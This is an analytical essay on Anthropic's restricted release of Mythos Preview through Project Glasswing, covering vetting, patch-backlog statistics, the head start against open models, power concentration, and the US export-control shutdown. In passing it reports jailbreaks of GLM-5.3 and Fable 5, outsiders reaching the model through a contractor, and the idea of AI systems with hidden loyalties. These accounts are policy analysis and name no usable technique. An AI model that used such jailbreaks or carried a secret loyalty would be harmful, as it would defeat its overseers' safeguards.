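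After approval, both companies can monitor requests, refuse some of them and end a user's access. These checks provide better evidence of intent than an application because they are based on what users do. They work only if the company can see and understand the requests. Anthropic discovered the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview only after outsiders had gained access.

Many of the selection criteria are unpublished. Anthropic hasn't explained how it estimated that an attack could affect 100 million people, or which organisations it considered and left out. The US government helps review every new application for Specialized Access, but Anthropic's guidance doesn't specify what the government looks for or whether it can veto an applicant. OpenAI lists the factors it considers for Daybreak but not how it weighs them, and its support staff won't tell rejected applicants about the checks behind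 the result.

Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of exact thresholds would help impostors pass. But rejected applicants need a way to correct mistakes. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Blue because of an error in its own verification process, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. The companies could publish how many applicants they reject, from which countries and for what broad reasons, without giving impostors much help.

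## Did restricting AI models give defenders a useful head start?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that chosen organisations could repair important software before attackers had a model as good. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

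KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies like Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly, so outsiders can't count most of the partners' fixes. The public counts cover a separate effort, in which Anthropic scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

### From 38,000 findings to 629 patches

Anthropic opened a public dashboard of this open-source work in May and last updated it on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The dashboard's counts include flaws of every severity.

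| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Most of the possible flaws have been identified only by a model and are still unconfirmed. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. The confirmed flaws include some that had already been reported and some that maintainers don't intend to fix. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed that severity for only 1,094.

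The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled between May and November, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers were releasing about 100 patches a month. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. In the earlier model, f was roughly 0.03 a month, compared with 0.2 for a recipient that could fix flaws quickly.

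The true position is probably somewhat better, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. It also sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review, so some of those flaws may not be real.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, judges the project more harshly. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes and 1,670 duplicates, and took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's findings sat in a queue. Both numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, which has a dated entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. But the dashboard for the same day shows 629 patches, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so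 the duplicates are not evidence that other people found the flaws. VulnCheck is right that the backlog is growing, which is true with either count of fixes.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

Mythos Preview made flaws much easier to find, but people still do most of the work after that. A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. Anthropic hired six security firms to do this, but in November it still had many confirmed flaws that it hadn't had the capacity to report. The maintainer then has to understand the report and write a patch that doesn't break anything else. Testing the patch takes time, but skipping it is risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

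Maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor bug reports written by AI, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said then that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but this average presumably excludes the large majority of flaws, which were still unpatched.

Anthropic also gave a more hopeful reason for the low number of patches in May, which was that its 90-day disclosure window had only just begun. That window had closed by late August for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches counted in November had been for those early reports, they would cover only about two-fifths of them. (Anthropic later discovered that some of its reports were duplicates, so the real share could be a little higher.)

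The deadline seems to have put little pressure on maintainers. On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that it still hadn't published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero's deadline worked because software makers knew the team would publish. Anthropic had good reasons to be more lenient with overloaded volunteers, and publishing a large batch of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers. But its leniency also left users exposed to flaws they hadn't been told about.

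In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them. This avoids the queue for outside review but leaves maintainers to check the findings themselves. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of these reports. They had decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl may not be typical, but maintainers who get similar results will spend most of their review time on false alarms.

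Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is over three times the number of patches Anthropic has recorded for its reports to open-source projects since that work began. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff and didn't need to persuade anyone else to act. They used Opus 4.7, a model that was already public. Exclusive access to Mythos Preview mattered less here than having engineers available to write patches.

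### How long the head start lasted

The head start began on 7 April, when the first partners got Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview. Both models were released in April, and they made some of the largest advances the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever measured on hacking tasks. But OpenAI also limited what most users could do with its model, so the date when a comparable open-weight model became available matters more for measuring the head start.

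AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated how far open-weight models were behind the most capable models. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released in June. AISI gave it 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

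The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking skill to a model from February. AISI warned, however, that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview. The company gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and had published the model's files by early September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They wrote on 29 September that models comparable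 to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which gains if open competitors look dangerous, but the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 capable. In Irregular's tests, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but not at running a whole attack.

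The research group Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The table applies each estimate to Mythos Preview, counting from 7 April.

| Basis for the date | Estimated delay | When an open model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exploit tests of GLM-5.3 | About 5 months | By early September 2026 |
| AISI, from earlier models | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
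| Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October or November 2026 |
| Anthropic's forecast of 2 June | 6 to 12 months from that date | December 2026 to June 2027 |

The head start therefore probably lasted between five and seven months. It ended sooner than Anthropic expected, because GLM-5.3 arrived only about three months after Anthropic's forecast. The forecast was about "many" companies, so it may still prove accurate, but attackers need only one such model.

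Most defenders got much less than five months. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June had at most three months. OpenAI gave approved defenders fuller access to GPT-5.5 from May, but defenders whom neither company had approved had to wait. Anthropic's public Fable model redirected requests to find flaws until September, so ordinary defenders got that ability from Anthropic around the time attackers could download GLM-5.3.

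The usual disclosure rules also took up much of the time. If a partner found a flaw in somebody else's software in early June, a 90-day deadline would have expired in early September, and users would still have had to install the patch after that.

### Outsiders on the first day

The restriction on Mythos Preview had already failed once by then. A handful of outsiders got into the model on 7 April and were still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg reported on them. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

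The outsiders got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, so stricter checks on Glasswing's partners wouldn't have helped. Anyone who restricts a model has to vet suppliers as carefully as recipients, but suppliers are much easier to overlook because they don't apply for access.

The outsiders reportedly used the model regularly but not for hacking. The evidence is thin, since Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. David Lindner, the security chief who thought the leak was bound to happen, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had got in, China already had too. That is possible, but he offered no evidence, and the group included a contractor's worker, an advantage most spies would first have to obtain.

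If the reports are right, the leak barely shortened the head start, mainly because of who the outsiders happened to be. The leak reflects worse on Anthropic's monitoring, because a criminal group could have stockpiled many exploits in those two weeks.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical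 infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

There is little direct evidence that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, though the rise began at about the time the model became available. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. It was still early, and an attacker who runs a model on a private machine leaves no records with an AI company, so a link could have gone unnoticed. But attackers could also have been using older and cheaper models with better tools.

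Even if GLM-5.3 caused the rise, that wouldn't show that restricting Mythos Preview had failed. The restriction was only meant to delay attackers, so we should expect more attacks once the delay ends. It should be judged against what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Attacks might then have risen in the spring, when the flaws that Glasswing's partners later fixed were still unpatched. But millions more defenders could also have started searching their own code five months sooner.

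Nobody can observe that alternative, but some comparisons would come close:

- Researchers could compare programs that Glasswing scanned with similar programs that it didn't, and see whether attackers broke into the scanned ones less often after September.
- They could compare the organisations that joined in June with similar ones that Anthropic considered and left out. Anthropic would have to disclose who those were.
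- They could take the flaws that attackers used in the autumn and check how many Anthropic had already found.

The third comparison should eventually be possible from public data. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger contains a hash, like the one Charlie Miller posted to prove he had written his exploit, and Anthropic reveals the details later. Anyone can then check when Anthropic recorded a flaw and whether a patch existed before attackers used it. A flaw patched in time would count in favour of the programme. If attackers used a flaw that was still in Anthropic's queue, the software's owner lost months in which a warning might have helped.

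VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if maintainers had patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, and the catalogue leaves out thousands of findings that are still secret.

The British agency's remark that basic precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks may be more revealing. If that's right, most attackers probably didn't need a rare, unknown flaw. They could have used stolen passwords or flaws whose patches the victim hadn't installed. Finding more zero-days in major software would do little to prevent attacks like these.

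If the resold access came from ordinary accounts, the AI companies failed to control their regular customers. Resale of an approved account would be more serious, because the buyer would get reduced safeguards without passing any check.

### Was the delay wasted?

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (June 2026) argued that a head start is worth little unless somebody uses it to strengthen weak defenders. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives a country time to make and distribute vaccines. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, but its vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones and many elderly people hadn't taken them, so a wave of deaths followed when it lifted its Covid restrictions.

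Glasswing's first partners were among the most capable defenders in the world. Ee and Kraprayoon were more worried about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems and can't match the salaries that banks pay security staff. Such organisations have survived partly because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. AI removes that protection by reducing the skilled work each attack takes. Giving a hospital access to Mythos Preview wouldn't solve the problem, since it might have nobody who could use the model without disrupting patient care.

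They proposed a government-backed programme with three stages:

1. Choose whom to help first. The programme would favour services such as water and power, whose loss would do immediate harm, and products that many organisations depend on.
2. Turn the models into tools that a hospital or water company can safely run. National laboratories could test these on digital copies of real control systems. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on patching tools for hospitals.
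3. Send engineers to install the tools, because many of these organisations couldn't do it themselves.

The results support much of this argument. Organisations with their own engineers, such as Mozilla, fixed flaws quickly, while volunteers fell behind. The autumn attacks mostly exploited poor security practice, and the FBI's warning was about critical infrastructure. Ee and Kraprayoon had also assumed that open models were about eight months behind, but the defenders they worried about had even less time.

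Anthropic moved in the direction they recommended. It added utilities and healthcare organisations to Glasswing in June, and from August it worked with security companies, whose products a small hospital could use without running the model. But these steps came two and four months into a head start of five to seven months, and Anthropic hasn't published separate results for the hospitals or utilities.

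Every hospital that installs the Firefox update benefits from Mozilla's repairs, so the head start wasn't entirely wasted. Such repairs don't help with weak passwords or with old medical devices that nobody can update.

The larger problem with Ee and Kraprayoon's plan is how long it would take. They say that training skilled staff could take years and that operators should trust automated tools only gradually. A government that had started on the day Mythos Preview was announced would barely have begun its tests when GLM-5.3 became available to download. For the next dangerous capability, the tools, funding and engineers would need to be in place before an AI company starts choosing recipients.

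## Does access for a chosen few concentrate power?

Project Glasswing gave its members a head start on attackers, and on every bank, government and researcher that Anthropic hadn't chosen. This could shift power in four ways. Recipients may learn of weaknesses in other people's systems. They may gain a commercial lead over rivals who have to use a weaker model. The giver decides whose security gets priority when it chooses recipients. And if the capability is strong enough, a small group that holds it alone might use it to seize political power or entrench power it already has.

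### Who had to wait in 2026

The first 50 or so organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos model were mainly American, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). Several large American banks had early access, and on 21 April three people familiar with the plans said European banks would get it soon, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).

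European officials spent the next six weeks asking for access to Mythos. The European Parliament examined the model's risks on 6 May, but Anthropic did not attend and blamed the short notice of the invitation, according to Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that European Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco at the end of the month to request access. Meanwhile, OpenAI approached the customers Anthropic had left out. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the EU's member states, according to Payment Expert (2026).

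The June expansion brought in the first large group of foreign members. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a *Financial Times* list of 14 countries, all friendly to the United States: eight in Europe, plus Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. The new members included Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, and a few Indian organisations, whose names are undisclosed according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). BT was the first British company to say publicly that it had joined, according to Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026).

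The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access at the start of June but lost it within about two weeks, when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept access to Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) concluded in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access. AFP reported in *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

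Big British banks were still waiting for Mythos in mid-July, twelve weeks after the report that European banks would get access soon. Harriet Rees, a bank executive who advises the British government on AI, told Reuters that very few banks in Britain had it, mainly the local operations of American lenders. Seers reports in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that the chief executive of one large British bank had no date for getting access. Anthropic said it had begun the rollout outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government.

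Independent researchers had even less chance of getting access. Anthropic's April announcement told only open-source maintainers how to apply, and other security researchers couldn't apply for access to a Mythos model until October. Apart from government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, few people without a stake in the programme could check what Anthropic said about the model.

### What members gained over everyone else

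When a company scans an open-source library that its own products use, any flaw it finds also gives it a way to attack every rival that uses the library, until the flaw is patched. There is no public evidence that a Glasswing member has attacked a rival this way. Doing so would usually be a crime, and a well-known software maker could lose far more by being caught than it could gain from the attack.

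Intelligence agencies are a more realistic worry because they break into other people's systems legally. Constantin reports that the roughly 200 organisations with the preview included the US government. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* mentions early media reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) might already have used Mythos in offensive operations. That is thin evidence, but an agency would benefit from early access even if it never used the model to attack anyone. It could run Mythos on common software to learn which of the flaws it was keeping secret other people were about to find, and use those flaws before they were patched.

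Anthropic itself has probably learned more than any recipient. It intends to get flaws fixed, but because of the reporting backlog, it has a private list of many thousands of possible weaknesses, mostly unconfirmed, in programs that much of the world uses.

The commercial lead is easier to date. Asterisk notes that in late May a small group of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model. From 9 June, except while the US order was in force, other firms could use Fable 5, which had nearly all of Mythos 5's abilities outside the restricted subjects. Mythos Preview's main advantage was in security, and a bank doesn't win many customers by fixing its software two months before a competitor. Early access could matter much more to companies that sell security products.

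A permanent two-month lag in access doesn't compound by itself, though Asterisk warns that it could quickly do so once models do more economically valuable work. If the benefit a firm gets from the best model doubles every year, a firm that always gets new models two months late would have about 89 per cent of its rival's benefit, both now and in ten years. The relative gap widens if the early firm uses its lead to gain a lasting advantage, for instance by investing the extra profit in research or signing customers to long contracts. It also widens if using one model early helps a firm get the next one sooner.

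### Whose security counts

Anthropic estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a reasonable way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, but it favours global companies and large countries. Only about 16 countries have at least 100 million inhabitants. An attack that shut down every power station in the Netherlands would be a catastrophe for the country, but it would directly affect only about 18 million people.

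Anthropic didn't describe the figure as a minimum, and the Netherlands is on the *Financial Times* list. But the list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. People there benefit when Apple or Microsoft repairs its products, but those repairs don't fix software that only a bank in Nairobi uses. Anthropic has said it wants to expand its geographical reach much further.

An American company also tends to know American organisations best, and it can vet a water company in California more easily than a foreign one. Anthropic's first list could therefore have favoured the United States without Anthropic intending it.

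### Could exclusive access help someone seize power?

The most extreme danger is a coup, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written before Mythos existed. Coups normally need many people to cooperate, such as soldiers who obey orders and officials who keep the government running, and they fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do much of these people's work, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

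They describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Developers could hide secret loyalties in systems that a government later relies on. And a few people in an AI company or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup.

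The argument that exclusive access concentrates power depends on four assumptions. The AI has to be much better than human experts at tasks that matter in a struggle for power. The group with access has to be well ahead of everyone else who has AI, including rival companies and foreign governments. It has to be able to use the AI without colleagues, auditors or the AI itself stopping it. And it has to turn its advantage into control of armed forces or institutions before others catch up or notice.

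The strongest objection concerns this last step. Even with good plans and designs, somebody has to build the weapons or win over the troops, and that probably takes longer than a lead in AI lasts. Mythos Preview had close rivals within about five months, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. The objection would weaken if AI sped up AI research so much that the leading company pulled far ahead, which is one reason Davidson and colleagues expect exclusive access to become more dangerous.

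The objection is also weaker against a government trying to keep the power it already has. A ruling party that can read the opposition's messages before an election doesn't need to build an army. Exclusive access to a model that finds flaws in phones could give a government a few months of the kind of surveillance Hacking Team sold, and the government wouldn't have to pay a broker for exploits.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful systems with several independent parties so that no single party has exclusive access. By that standard, Glasswing was safer than keeping Mythos Preview inside Anthropic, where a handful of executives would have controlled it. But 200 recipients can check one another only if some of them have the independence and authority to do so. The partners Anthropic named in April were technology companies, a bank and an open-source foundation. Adding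 similar companies spreads the commercial advantage but doesn't give a court or a parliament a way to check what an intelligence agency does with the model.

### Four criticisms

In *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Stimson Center, a foreign policy research organisation in Washington, argues mainly that effort should go into defence rather than restricting access. It says restrictions gain only a little time, because open models follow 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. It wants governments to spend that time and money on patching and on systems that can survive an attack, and it notes that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. It also favours open models because outsiders can study them and poorer countries can adapt them cheaply.

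The Stimson Center predicted on 29 June that an open model with the same risky capabilities would arrive within a year, and GLM-5.3 came close to matching them in about two months. The center's claim that restriction takes resources from defence is less convincing. Restricting a model costs little compared with repairing a country's infrastructure, and nothing suggests that the budget cut was meant to pay for the restriction. Restriction can also help defence by giving defenders time to make repairs. The center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

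Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, cares more about who decides. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he argues that private companies are deciding who may work with the best models and what research those people may do, and that "good intentions are not a governance system".

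Konwinski's main example is about how Anthropic treated competitors. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic told users if a safeguard had sent their request to an older model, except when they seemed to be training a competing model on Fable's answers. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made these cases visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center. The company was using the same system to protect the public from attackers and itself from competitors, and at first it hid only the second use. That is good evidence for Konwinski's claim, although copying a model can also spread its dangerous abilities.

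Konwinski compares AI with the internet, which grew because engineers kept its basic protocols open to anyone. The comparison fits research better than hacking, because AI models can write exploits and internet protocols can't. As an alternative, he proposes a research commons, with enough public and private money for scientists outside the big companies to work on frontier models. Somebody would still have to decide who could use the commons' most dangerous models.

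Tanya Verma's *The Closing of the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 10 April, three days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Its title presents the moment as the end of an open period, which is fair in one respect. From the release of ChatGPT in 2022 until then, anyone who could pay for a subscription could generally use the best model a company had announced, although companies also had stronger ones they hadn't released.

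A commenter on the forum Hacker News called the essay premature, expecting that in a few months Anthropic would be selling Mythos like any other model while saying that a newer one was too powerful for the public. The prediction was roughly right. Anthropic was selling Fable to everyone by June, with safeguards, and it has since kept the less restricted version of each new model for approved users. The public has kept getting better models, but it still can't use the best one for everything that an approved user can.

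Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is most concerned about countries that don't build frontier models. In *Cut Off*, he expects three pressures to keep access scarce. Companies will withhold models to prevent misuse and copying. The US government, once it has a formal role in deciding who gets access, will use that role as leverage in other disputes. Companies also won't have enough computing power to serve everyone.

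Once Microsoft has written a program, each extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so a large foreign market is hard to refuse. An AI company, however, needs scarce chips for every answer its model gives. Serving a new country may mean serving existing customers less, so the country's size gives it little bargaining power. Falling prices don't solve this, because last year's model gets cheap while the newest one stays expensive.

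The US order cut off ENISA within weeks of Leicht's essay, much as he had feared. But the countries he worried about had more alternatives than he expected. ENISA got OpenAI's latest models before it got Mythos 5, and Rees suggested that British banks build relationships with AI companies in France and China. These alternatives reduce the harm from losing any one model, but OpenAI's models may be no help if the US government can restrict them too.

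### Do the replies hold up?

Anthropic's main defence is that a wide release would also have given attackers the capabilities. The evidence supports this, since in April Anthropic had no safeguards it considered good enough. Konwinski and the Stimson Center accept that the danger was real.

But this is a reason not to give the model to everyone, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose those 50 organisations. A large British bank is no more likely than JPMorganChase to misuse Mythos. Adding it would have slightly increased the risk of a leak, as adding any organisation does. Limited staff, computing power and time to vet applicants better explain the order in which Anthropic admitted members, and from June the US government's restrictions also mattered. None of these means that the organisations left waiting needed the model less.

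The second reply is that the restriction was meant to be temporary. On 2 June Anthropic said it was working as quickly as it could to make similar abilities generally available. It released Fable 5 a week later, and from September it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws. AI companies also have a financial reason to release models widely. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that companies recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up.

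That incentive applies to the model as a whole, but not necessarily to its most dangerous functions. Anthropic can sell Fable to everyone and still refuse to let most customers write exploits with it. Eight months after the first announcement, that restriction remains. It may well be justified, but it means that the practice of restricting models is less temporary than the limited release of each one.

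The third reply, that membership grew, is true. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and individual professionals could apply for a Mythos model by October. But early access matters most while few others have it, so an organisation that joined in June gained much less than one that joined in April. The US order also reversed this growth among foreign members. Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reports that at the end of June, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to certain American organisations.

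The record supports restricting access in April much better than it supports how Anthropic and the US government distributed it afterwards. Members' commercial advantage was probably small and brief. The stronger criticism is that one company, and then one government, decided which countries' banks and agencies would wait, and those who waited had no right of appeal.

### How to recognise a lasting advantage

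One sign of concentrating power would be the same organisations getting access first every time. Researchers could compare the April list with the first recipients of each later model, if Anthropic published the lists. Glasswing's members already have an advantage because they can move to the highest tier of Anthropic's verification programme without a new review for current models.

Another sign would be a growing delay between when the first recipients get access and when others do. So far the delay doesn't seem to be growing. The first large group of foreign organisations got Mythos Preview eight weeks after the first members, and ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, but approved individuals could use Mythos 5.2 within four weeks of its release. These groups aren't strictly comparable, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

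If early access gave member companies only a temporary advantage, the gap in security and profits between them and similar firms that joined later should stop growing once those firms have the same model. Insurers could check part of this, since they know which customers claim for cyberattacks. A bank that joined in April and still had fewer successful attacks two years later might have had a better security team from the start, so researchers would also need to compare its record from before April with those of the later firms.

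A lasting political advantage would be much harder to detect, because the agencies most able to exploit early access keep their operations secret. An independent inspector could ask an intelligence agency to list every flaw it found with a restricted model and when it reported each one to the software's maker. If the agency routinely withheld the flaws until the public got the same model, it would be using its early access for its own operations and leaving the software's users exposed.

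## Who ends up controlling access, the giver or the recipient?

In April 2026 Anthropic chose the organisations that could use Mythos Preview, with advice from US security agencies. By late June the US government was deciding who could use its successor, Mythos 5.

A powerful recipient captures the giver if it can dictate who else receives the capability, or on what terms. The giver can also capture its overseers, if they depend so heavily on its product, information or goodwill that they avoid decisions it would dislike. Influence alone isn't capture. A government that bans unsafe models from every company is acting within its role, but it would be capturing a company if it used the same power to win an unrelated argument. A company's engineers can likewise persuade an agency to drop an unworkable rule without capturing it.

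Britain had little left to bargain with once the Americans knew why an atomic bomb should work. Anthropic could still cut off any recipient, but this protected the company less than one might expect. The US government has unusual power over Anthropic because it uses the company's models, tests them and can restrict their export.

### From a voluntary scheme to a ban in ten days

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for federal screening of AI models. The director of the NSA would decide which models it covered, based on a classified test of hacking skill. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that its section on the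 scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Anthropic and the government had already clashed over which partners should have access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The company named in press reports denied having ties to China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Fable 5.

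Fable, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, came out on 9 June. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that made Fable identify software flaws when its safeguards should have blocked the request, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking capabilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's. Axios found that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested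 at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners, so it had good financial reasons to keep the matter private.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued instead, and at 5.21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive that barred it from letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law had restricted the bird flu researchers in much the same way. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first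 known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Because Anthropic could end access to its models at any time, the government could cut off every recipient by sending the company one letter.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or started on a fix, but that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness".

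The government's case was stronger than one small jailbreak might suggest. Anthropic had been saying since April that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and only Fable's safeguards kept Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public. When officials heard that there was a way around those safeguards, they couldn't know on the first day how serious it was. An official told Axios that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

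Semafor reported a further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access with the company.

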